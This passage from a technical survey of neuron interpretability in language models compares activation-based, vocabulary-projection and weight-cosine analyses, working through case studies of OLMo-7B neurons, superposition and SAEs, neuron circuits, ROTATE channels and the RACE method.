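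Combining the evidence helped SAE features much more than neurons on the input test. For the SAE features in the table, the score rose from 56.4% with MaxAct alone to 62.7% with all the evidence in one prompt. For neurons, it rose from 85.6% to 86.2%, which is within the margin of error. MaxAct++, which produces more careful input-centred descriptions, beat every combination for neurons. Neurons therefore benefit mostly on the output side, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that joined descriptions did best.

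They suggest that steering works less well in MLP layers because each layer changes the residual stream only gradually. A census by Oh and colleagues supports this. For every neuron in three copies of their 405-million-parameter model, they examined which contexts activate it, how it affects the neurons that read the stream later, and how far it moves the next-token scores. Only about one neuron in twelve moved the scores by more than a quarter of the gap between the two highest scores. Five in six of these were in the last quarter of the layers.

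About seven in ten neurons instead wrote against their own reading direction and affected later neurons, with little direct effect on the scores. A token list for one of these neurons may describe its weights correctly but have little to do with its role. The proportions depend on the cut-off. They also come from ordinary GELU neurons, so Llama's gated neurons may divide differently.

### When two correct descriptions differ

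Gur-Arieh and colleagues read the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B and sorted the pairs by how they were related:

- In 41% of cases, the two descriptions were similar.
- In 23%, they covered different aspects of the feature that made sense together.
- In 23%, the tokens expressed a broader concept than the activating text.
- In 13%, the descriptions had no clear connection.

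One feature activates on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would have revealed alone. The researchers considered only descriptions that passed both tests, so the differences they often found were between accurate descriptions. They did not count how often descriptions of neurons differ.

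Output-centred descriptions can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for 1,850 SAE features that had never activated on a reference dataset, using the tokens these features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream but only 9% of those from MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts had only one ordinary token after the start marker, so some of these features may still never activate on normal text. The same method could test whether the "dead" neurons that Voita and colleagues found in OPT respond to something rare. The prompts should include suppressed tokens, because most token detectors in OPT suppress the tokens that activate them.

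The method has less to offer for a neuron whose role is hard to express in words, such as one that tracks position.

### Output roles and input-output classes in OLMo-7B

These comparisons leave out input-output analysis. Gerstner and Schütze included it by giving every neuron in OLMo-7B-0424 an input-output class and, where possible, one of the output roles from the GPT-2 study, such as prediction or suppression. The table adds typical and atypical neurons together.

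| Input-output class | Prediction | Suppression | Partition | Other role | No role | Share with a role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 21 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 238 | 8.5% |
| Conditional enrichment | 62 | 0 | 179 | 0 | 122,106 | 0.2% |
| Depletion | 187 | 0 | 112 | 2 | 546 | 35.5% |
| Conditional depletion | 87 | 1 | 37 | 2 | 12,356 | 1.0% |
| Proportional change | 136 | 206 | 155 | 2 | 23,443 | 2.1% |
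| Orthogonal output | 826 | 203 | 516 | 0 | 190,832 | 0.8% |
| All neurons | 1,319 | 410 | 1,000 | 6 | 349,521 | 0.8% |

Only 2,735 of the 352,256 neurons have an output role. Of these, 1,545 (56%) are orthogonal output neurons, compared with 55% of all neurons. Whether a neuron has an output role therefore barely helps predict whether it writes along a direction it reads.

These results are compatible, because a neuron can promote a clear set of tokens in response to unrelated information. A neuron with "orthogonal output" can therefore still have a clear function.

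Depletion is the clearest exception to the lack of association. More than a third of depletion neurons have an output role, compared with fewer than one in a hundred neurons overall. Depth could explain much of this, because depletion neurons and output roles are both most common in the last layers. Conditional enrichment neurons, which rarely have a role, are concentrated earlier. We would have to compare neurons within the same layer to know how much of the association is due to depth.

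The number of neurons with a role also depends heavily on the cut-offs. Gerstner and Schütze chose a variance threshold that gave exactly 1,000 partition neurons. They then set the kurtosis threshold for prediction and suppression neurons at about 231 above that of a normal distribution, high enough that none of them would also be partition neurons. Gurnee and colleagues used a kurtosis of 10 when they plotted prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2. A lower threshold would give many more OLMo neurons a role.

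The split between prediction and suppression is even less certain. A gated neuron can add or subtract its output weights, so Gerstner and Schütze guessed the usual sign of its activation from the cosine between w_gate and w_in. If the cosine is positive, the two readings should usually have the same sign, which gives a positive activation when the gate is open. They warn that this guess isn't very reliable, and one of their examples shows how it can fail.

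### A neuron that suppresses and promotes "again"

Neuron 31.9634 of OLMo-7B (neuron 9634 in layer 31, the last layer) has output weights (w_out) that point towards "again", while both of its reading vectors (w_in and w_gate) point away from it. The cosine with w_out is −0.85 for w_in and −0.72 for w_gate, so this is a depletion neuron. The cosine between w_gate and w_in is 0.72.

From these weights, we would expect the two readings to have the same sign most of the time. If the inputs were spread evenly over all directions, they would do so on a share of tokens equal to

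1 − arccos(0.72)/π ≈ 0.75.

In their GLUScope paper, Gerstner and Schütze checked this on about 20 million tokens of text. They counted how often each combination of signs occurred and looked at the strongest examples of each:

| Gate reading | Linear reading | Share of tokens | Effect on "again" | Pattern in the strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | at most 15% | promotes it | none found |
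| positive | negative | 67.7% | suppresses it | the next token is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| negative | positive | at most 15% | suppresses it | none found |
| negative | negative | 17.3% | promotes it | "again" is often the next token or a plausible one |

The readings have the same sign on at most 32% of tokens, rather than 75%. A likely reason is that the model's residual streams are not spread evenly. For example, if w_gate = (1, 0) and w_in = (0.72, 0.69), their cosine is about 0.72. On the stream (1, −2), the gate reading is 1 but the linear reading is 0.72 − 1.38 = −0.66. If most streams were like this one, the readings would usually have opposite signs even though the weights are similar.

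In the most common case, the gate is open and the linear reading is negative, which means the stream leans towards "again" along w_in. The activation is therefore negative and the neuron subtracts "again", as expected of a depletion neuron. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this helps the model choose "meanwhile" or "instead" over the fairly similar "again".

When both readings are negative, the stream leans towards "again" along both reading vectors. But the gate is closed, which makes the activation positive. With readings of −1 and −4, the activation is (−0.27) × (−4) = 1.08, so the neuron adds "again". A typical example is the token "once", as in "once again". The neuron thus strengthens "again" where it is most likely to be the right word, the opposite of what we would expect from the neuron's class.

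A tool that lists only the strongest activations would miss this. This neuron's extreme activations are 3.48 and −5.12, both with the gate open. When both readings are negative, the activation never exceeds 1.58, and since Swish never falls below −0.278, even 1.58 requires a linear reading of about −5.7 or lower. We see the "again" examples only when we sort the activations by the signs of both readings.

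The output role is also misleading. The neuron suppresses "again" on at least two thirds of tokens, but it counts as a prediction neuron because its output weights favour "again" and the cosine between w_gate and w_in is positive.

No later layers can counteract this neuron, so its output weights should describe its direct effect quite well, apart from the final normalisation. But we don't know how much the model relies on it. A good test would be to ablate it only on tokens where both readings are negative and check whether "again" becomes less likely, then do the same on tokens where it normally suppresses "again".

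### Agreement on "review" and a borderline case for "these"

The three analyses agree much better about neuron 28.4737. Its output weights promote "review", and both reading vectors point in a similar direction. It activates most strongly (13.75) on the line break after a description of an e-book, where the next word is "Reviews". Its strongest negative activation is only −2.25. The neuron seems to detect when "review" is likely and raise its probability further.

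Even here, the neuron's class is less certain than its interpretation, because the cosine between w_gate and w_out is 0.505, just above the cut-off of 0.5. At a cut-off of 0.51, the neuron would be classed as a conditional enrichment neuron.

Neuron 29.10900 is on the other side of the −0.5 threshold for the cosine between w_gate and w_out, at −0.4992. Its cosine between w_in and w_out is −0.58, so it counts as a conditional depletion neuron. If the cosine between w_gate and w_out were −0.5001, it would count as a depletion neuron, although its behaviour would hardly change.

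The neuron's output weights promote "these". Its gate vector points towards "today" and "nowadays", and both the gate vector and w_in point away from "these". The neuron therefore has a large positive activation when the stream favours words about the present but not "these", and then promotes "these". Gerstner and Schütze think this helps the model to predict the phrase "these days". The strongest example (activation 12.79) comes at the end of a remark about how quickly social media tools change. "These days" would fit there, but the actual next token is a full stop, so the example supports their interpretation only weakly.

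The neuron reduces the signal it reads, which is the absence of "these", so it promotes the word. Someone who knew only that it was a depletion neuron for "these" might expect it to suppress the word.

The table shows what we might have concluded about each neuron from one analysis alone.

| Neuron | From the strongest activating text | From the output weights | From the cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
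| 31.9634 | It responds where words like "meanwhile" come next. | It promotes or suppresses "again". | It weakens the directions it reads. |
| 28.4737 | It responds where a review is about to begin. | It promotes or suppresses "review". | It strengthens the direction it reads. |
| 29.10900 | It responds to remarks about the present. | It promotes or suppresses "these". | It weakens one direction, depending on another. |

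We can't identify the word from the cosines, the normal sign from the output weights, or what the neuron adds from the strongest examples. For the "review" neuron, we could guess most of the full account from any two columns. But even with all three, we would miss the most interpretable behaviour of the "again" neuron, because the examples only cover cases where the gate is open.

### How typical are these neurons?

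Gerstner and Schütze chose these six neurons because they expected them to be interpretable, and acknowledge that this could be called cherry-picking. They considered only prediction and suppression neurons, which make up 0.5% of the model's neurons, and generally took the one with the highest kurtosis in each input-output class. All six are in the last four of 32 layers, where output weights are easiest to read as tokens. The cases show that the three analyses can fit together, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

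Their less systematic examples, many of which they picked because the neuron activated strongly on a particular name, are more mixed. Neuron 30.5372 activates on "Massachusetts" and promotes "Institute", which makes sense because of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Neuron 30.3143 activates on "Philippines", but its weights relate to officials, police and uncertain reports, and they couldn't explain the connection. They also couldn't explain why a neuron that activates on "Paris" has "score" among the top tokens of its weights.

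A fairer study would sample neurons at random from every layer and give each analysis to a different person. Each person would then predict the results of the other two analyses, including the sign of a gated neuron's activation. The case studies can't provide a fair test of agreement because the same researchers saw all the evidence before they interpreted each neuron.

### What each analysis costs

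Computing the cosines takes less than a minute per model. Finding the strongest examples for every neuron in OLMo-7B took Gerstner and Schütze about 25 hours, plus about 45 seconds for each neuron they wanted to display. The later GLUScope run, which recorded examples for all four sign combinations, took days, but it used different hardware, and Gerstner and Schütze say the code could be more efficient.

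Vocabulary projection also takes little compute. For all MLP neurons in Gemma-2 2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that VocabProj needs about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations and that MaxAct on 3.2 million tokens needs 3.9 × 10¹⁶, about 140 times as many.

Their figure for TokenChange, 9.9 × 10¹³ operations, seems too low for a whole model. Each neuron needs its own run with its activation held high. By their rule of six operations per parameter and token, a run on 1,024 tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹³ operations, so their total would cover only about eight neurons. Checking a few neurons with TokenChange therefore takes little computation, but covering all of the roughly 240,000 neurons would take about 75 times as much as MaxAct.

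## Is the single neuron the right unit to analyse?

Researchers who apply any of the three analyses to a single neuron assume that it does something worth describing on its own. The main objection is that a model may store more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. A neuron would then have to represent several features, and a feature might be spread across several neurons.

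### Why neurons might share features

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) calls a neuron polysemantic only if it responds to unrelated features. A neuron that responds to French text and to recipes counts, but one that responds to "school" and "schools" doesn't.

Two neurons can represent three features if the features share neurons. Suppose French text gives the neurons activations of (1, 0), code gives (0, 1) and recipes give (1, 1). The first neuron responds to both French and recipes, and the recipe feature needs both neurons. The two activations together still distinguish all three features, unless a text contains both French and code, which would also give (1, 1).

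The arrangement works best when such collisions are rare. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the usual assumption that far fewer features are active at any moment than there are neurons, and that there are far fewer neurons than features. If this is true, some neurons must be polysemantic, because there aren't enough for each feature to have its own. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) compares such a model to a compressed version of a larger network in which every neuron represents one concept.

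*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea in small ReLU networks trained on artificial data. In one experiment, a network had to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions, and the researchers varied how often the features occurred. Networks stored more features than they had dimensions when the features were rare enough.

The researchers chose the features in these networks, whereas we have no agreed way to count the features in a language model. Superposition also doesn't make every neuron polysemantic. The toy networks contained both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, and *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that some neurons in real models correspond to clear features, although such neurons seem rare in large language models.

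### What sharing does to each analysis

In an input-centred analysis, the examples that activate a neuron most strongly may reflect only one of its functions. If a neuron reaches an activation of 10 on French text and 6 on recipes, the top 20 examples could all be French. If it reaches 10 on both, the list will be mixed, and the annotator may see no pattern.

In an output-centred analysis, the list of top tokens is harder to interpret when a neuron's output weights mix several concepts. If w_out is an equal mixture of m perpendicular directions, its cosine with each is 1/√m. This is 0.71 for two directions but 0.2 for 25, so none of the 25 concepts would stand out in the list.

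In an input-output analysis, the cosine between a neuron's input and output weights can average over opposite functions. Suppose (1, 0) represents French and (0, 1) represents recipes. A ReLU neuron with w_in = (0.71, 0.71) and w_out = (0.71, −0.71) activates on both. It strengthens the French signal on French text and weakens the recipe signal on recipes. The cosine is zero, so the neuron counts as an orthogonal output neuron although it enriches one feature and depletes another.

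### Looking for features outside the neurons

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to separate features that share neurons. It turns a vector x, such as the residual stream or an MLP's output, into a longer list of feature activations,

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc),

and then rebuilds x as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its entry in f. Training favours an accurate copy of x with few non-zero entries in f.

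Let x₁ and x₂ be the activations of the two neurons in the example. An SAE could compute x₁ − x₂ for French, x₂ − x₁ for code and x₁ + x₂ − 1 for recipes. After ReLU, French text gives (1, 0, 0), code gives (0, 1, 0) and recipes give (0, 0, 1). Each feature then has its own number, which we could analyse much as we would a neuron.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) lists several drawbacks of SAEs. An SAE reconstructs x imperfectly, and the part it misses has no interpretation. Training can also split one concept into several narrow features, or leave a general feature inactive in some cases because a more specific one has taken them over. Following a model through its training also takes extra computation to fit SAEs along the way. Some features may not be single directions, which would be a problem for both SAEs and neurons.

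Computing singular vectors requires no training data. Stolfo and colleagues computed them for W_U, and the same can be done for an MLP's weight matrix. But a stream with 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 perpendicular directions, so this method can't give each feature a separate direction if there are more features than dimensions. It also ignores the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately.

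A related decomposition applies to bilinear layers, which are gated layers without Swish. Each neuron's activation is (w_gate·x)(w_in·x), so the layer's output along any chosen direction is a sum of products of pairs of coordinates of x. A single matrix can represent that sum, and its eigenvectors give the input directions that matter most. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) cites work by Pearce and colleagues (2025) that found interpretable components this way. Most current models use Swish or GELU in the gate, so the decomposition doesn't apply to them exactly.

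### Circuits made of neurons

Some features do seem to sit in one or a few neurons, such as the context neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found by sparse probing. SAEs also don't always beat simpler methods. Arora and colleagues cite two 2025 comparisons, by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, as evidence that supervised methods often outperform SAEs. *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Kantamneni comparison as finding mixed gains over direct probing. These comparisons are evidence against relying on SAEs, but not evidence that single neurons are better, because supervised methods use labelled examples.

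Arora and colleagues compared neurons and SAE features directly by looking for circuits, small parts of a model that are enough to produce a particular behaviour. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, which should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on the difference between the two verbs' scores, kept the top ones and mean-ablated the rest.

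A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the score difference that remains when every neuron outside the circuit is ablated. Suppose the difference is 5 in the full model, 1 with every neuron ablated and 4.8 with only the circuit left. Faithfulness is then (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95. Completeness uses the same formula after ablating the circuit and keeping everything else, so it should be close to zero. Circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect values on both measures, making them about as small as circuits built from SAE features.

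Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they treated the coordinates of an MLP's output vector as its neurons. These coordinates, like the BERT coordinates that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied, have no activation function of their own. Using the MLP's hidden units instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

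A small circuit doesn't show that each neuron in it has one meaning. The test sentences followed four templates and varied mainly in whether the subject was singular or plural, so a neuron that handles both plurals and medical text would appear to handle only plurals.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues examined what the neurons represent. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 neurons with a large estimated effect on the output of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used Choi and colleagues' descriptions to pick out 23 of these neurons and sort them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the neurons' activations changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

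They also took a single neuron from the "say a capital" group and scaled its activation to between zero and twice its normal value on 50 such questions. In most cases, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state. Huang and colleagues had found no task on which replacing one GPT-2 XL neuron changed the answer as expected, so this is good evidence that some neurons have a large and understandable role. It is weaker evidence about neurons in general, because the 23 neurons are only 9% of those in the circuit and the researchers chose them for their meaningful descriptions. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

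### Splitting one neuron into channels

Avrahamy and colleagues still analyse individual neurons, but try to split each neuron's weights into several parts, called vocabulary channels. Their method, ROTATE, works from the weights without running the model.

One analysis starts from the kurtosis of a neuron's vocabulary projection, which is high when the neuron strongly affects only a few tokens. It compared random neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B with neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama and 95% in OLMo.

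Mixing concepts in a weight vector lowers the kurtosis of its token scores. Suppose the vector is an equal mixture of m directions whose token scores are independent, and each direction has an excess kurtosis of K (kurtosis minus 3, the value for a normal distribution). The mixture then has an excess kurtosis of K/m. For example, mixing ten directions with K = 95 gives 9.5. A search for nearby directions with higher kurtosis might therefore recover the separate concepts.

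For a weight vector w, ROTATE looks for a vector v that minimises

−λ·log(1 + K(v)) + 1 − cos(v, w),

where K(v) is the excess kurtosis of v's vocabulary projection. The first term favours directions that affect few tokens, and the second keeps v close to w. The number λ sets the balance between them. With λ = 0.3, raising K from 2 to 50 lowers the first term by 0.85. This outweighs the cost of 0.4 if the cosine falls from 1 to 0.6.

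To produce v, the method multiplies w by a reflection matrix,

R = I − 2hhᵀ/‖h‖²,

and adjusts the vector h step by step. Take w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (−0.4, 0.8). Then h·w = 0.4 and ‖h‖² = 0.8, so Rw = w − 2 × (0.4/0.8) × h = w − h = (1, 0). The result has the same length as w and a cosine of 0.6 with it.

R is a reflection, although the method's name suggests a rotation. This makes little difference, because a reflection can map w to any other vector of the same length. Two reflections in a row, which make a rotation, gave almost the same results.

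Repeating the search usually finds the same channel again. After each search, ROTATE therefore masks the tokens whose scores are furthest from the average, so that they no longer count towards the kurtosis. In a test with 20 searches per neuron, the channels accounted for 78% of the length of w with masking and 19% without it. The main experiments used 50 searches per weight vector.

Channels can separate functions of a neuron that a single token list would mix. One example is a neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. Its activation is 2.76 on code with comparisons and minus signs, and −4.53 on "it wasn't until 1817". One channel of w_gate contains forms of "negative" and another contains forms of "until". The channels of w_out suggest that the neuron promotes words such as "positive" and "negative" when its activation is positive, and "wasn't", "until" and "wait" when it is negative.

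The channels' token lists include many tokens that are missing from the neuron's original list. In a sample of 20 Gemma neurons, 97.1% of the channels' top 50 tokens were outside the top 200 of the full weight vector. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the 128,000 we would expect from random tokens. The full vector therefore hardly favours many of the listed tokens, so we need tests on real activations to know whether the channels describe the neuron.

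### How well the channels describe a neuron

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons from each of two layers in two models. A language model described each channel of w_gate from its top tokens and the text that activates it most, so the descriptions need data even though the search for channels does not. Another prompt then produced 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 neutral ones. The channel passed the faithfulness test, which is a different measure from the faithfulness of a circuit, if the neuron's activation was significantly higher on the sentences that fit the description.

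The completeness test used 100 of the 1,000 texts that activated each neuron most strongly. Each text was matched to the channel that fit it best, and a language model then had to pick that channel's description from five, four of which came from other neurons.

The SAE baselines used the features most similar to the neuron's weights. The first used existing descriptions of those features, and the second used descriptions produced in the same way as those for the ROTATE channels.

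| Test and method | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness, SAE with existing descriptions | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness, SAE with new descriptions | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness, random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
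| Completeness, SAE with existing descriptions | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Completeness, SAE with new descriptions | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Completeness, random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

ROTATE outperformed both baselines in every layer, but more than half of its Gemma channels failed the faithfulness test. The SAEs were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to decompose a neuron's weights, so the comparison doesn't show that ROTATE finds better features in general. The completeness scores also cover only a neuron's strongest activations, since the 1,000 texts came from a dataset of 2 million tokens.

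The ablations test whether the channels are separate. To remove a channel v of length 1 from w, Avrahamy and colleagues compute w − (w·v)v. If w = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (1, 0), this leaves (0, 0.8). The dot product with the stream (2, 0) falls from 1.2 to 0, while the dot product with (0, 2) stays at 1.6.

In the real neurons, removing the channel that best matched an input brought the activation close to zero, while removing a different channel left it nearly unchanged. Part of this difference is expected, because each input was assigned to the channel with which it had the largest dot product, so removing that channel was likely to have the largest effect. The result shows that the channels divide up the neuron's inputs, but not that they act as separate functions in the model.

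For w_out, they inserted a scaled-up copy of the weights into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and counted the words it produced. Removing a channel made its own tokens 87% to 90% less frequent, while removing another channel made them 14% to 24% more frequent on average. These effects are large and specific, but the prompt shows what the model can decode from the vector, not what the neuron does in ordinary text.

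They also merged the channel descriptions of w_gate and w_in into descriptions of whole neurons, and compared these with two older kinds of description for 150 Llama neurons. A language model was given a text that activates the neuron and picked the description that explained it better. On texts ranked 100 to 500 by activation, ROTATE won 63% to 69% of comparisons with the descriptions by Choi and colleagues. The other older descriptions were based on both top examples and token lists, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues had recommended. ROTATE nearly tied with these on the strongest 100 examples and did better on weaker ones.

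This comparison favours broad descriptions even more than simulation scoring does, because the judge saw only texts that activate the neuron. For a fragment of C++ code about host names, the judge preferred a description that listed sleep, returning, bursting, central locations, hanging and code that filters arrays over one that mentioned only sleep and common words.

Avrahamy and colleagues chose the main layers because their weights are easier to read as tokens. Other layers they tested also scored above chance, but completeness fell to 36% in layer 8 of Llama. ROTATE can't find functions that have little to do with particular tokens, such as those of entropy and positional neurons. The judges were language models too. In a check of 50 examples for each judging task, they agreed with three human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, which makes the judgements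 more credible but doesn't remove the bias towards broad descriptions.

### Neurons that cancel each other

A ROTATE channel comes from one neuron's weights, but later layers read only the sum of what all the neurons write. Wang and colleagues show how parts of those writes cancel. Let v_j be the vector that neuron j adds to the stream, so that the layer's output is the sum of all the v_j, and let d be the direction of that output, with length 1. Each neuron's write splits into two parts,

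v_j = e_j·d + q_j, where e_j = v_j·d

and q_j is perpendicular to d. The total has no perpendicular part, so the q_j must add up to zero, while the e_j add up to the length of the layer's output.

| Neuron | What it writes | Length | Part along the sum | Part at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2 | 1 |
| B | (1, −3) | 3.16 | 1 | −3 |
| C | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 |

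Neuron B writes the longest vector in this invented layer but contributes only a quarter of the length of the sum. Removing B would change the layer's output from (4, 0) to (3, 3), turning it by 45 degrees. B mostly cancels the second coordinate of what A and C write, which we couldn't learn from B's weights alone.

The equation is true of any set of vectors, so it doesn't measure how much cancellation there is in a real model. But in Dam and Gopalakrishnan's measurements, open weakening neurons largely cancelled the effect of open strengthening ones.

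Wang and colleagues' method, RACE, uses e_j to find neurons that matter for a type of task. It averages e_j over many tokens and lowers the score if the average is uncertain, so a neuron that contributes steadily ranks above one with a few large contributions. They also exclude neurons that rank highly on general Wikipedia text. RACE would rank neuron B no higher than C, so it finds neurons that push in the layer's overall direction but can miss those that correct it.

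They tested the ranking by setting the top 1% of MLP neurons in each layer of Qwen3-4B to zero, about 3,500 neurons in total. Zeroing the neurons selected for code raised perplexity by 77% on programming problems, 24% on mathematics and 3% on Wikipedia text. Zeroing those selected for mathematics raised it by 129% on mathematics, 25% on programming problems and 3% on Wikipedia text.

These neurons matter for their tasks as a group, but that doesn't show that any one of them represents code or mathematics. The three neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for "social security" were also much more specific together than separately.

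The same approach can target a narrower behaviour. Wang and colleagues selected ten neurons per layer for Python comprehensions, a compact way of building a list from another list. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the number of answers with a comprehension from 55 to 16 on one set of programming problems. Of those 16 answers, 14 were correct, but this excludes answers that no longer contained a comprehension. In one of the excluded answers, the model wrote "[num**2]" where it had previously squared every number in a list, so at least part of the drop came from broken code rather than a change of style.
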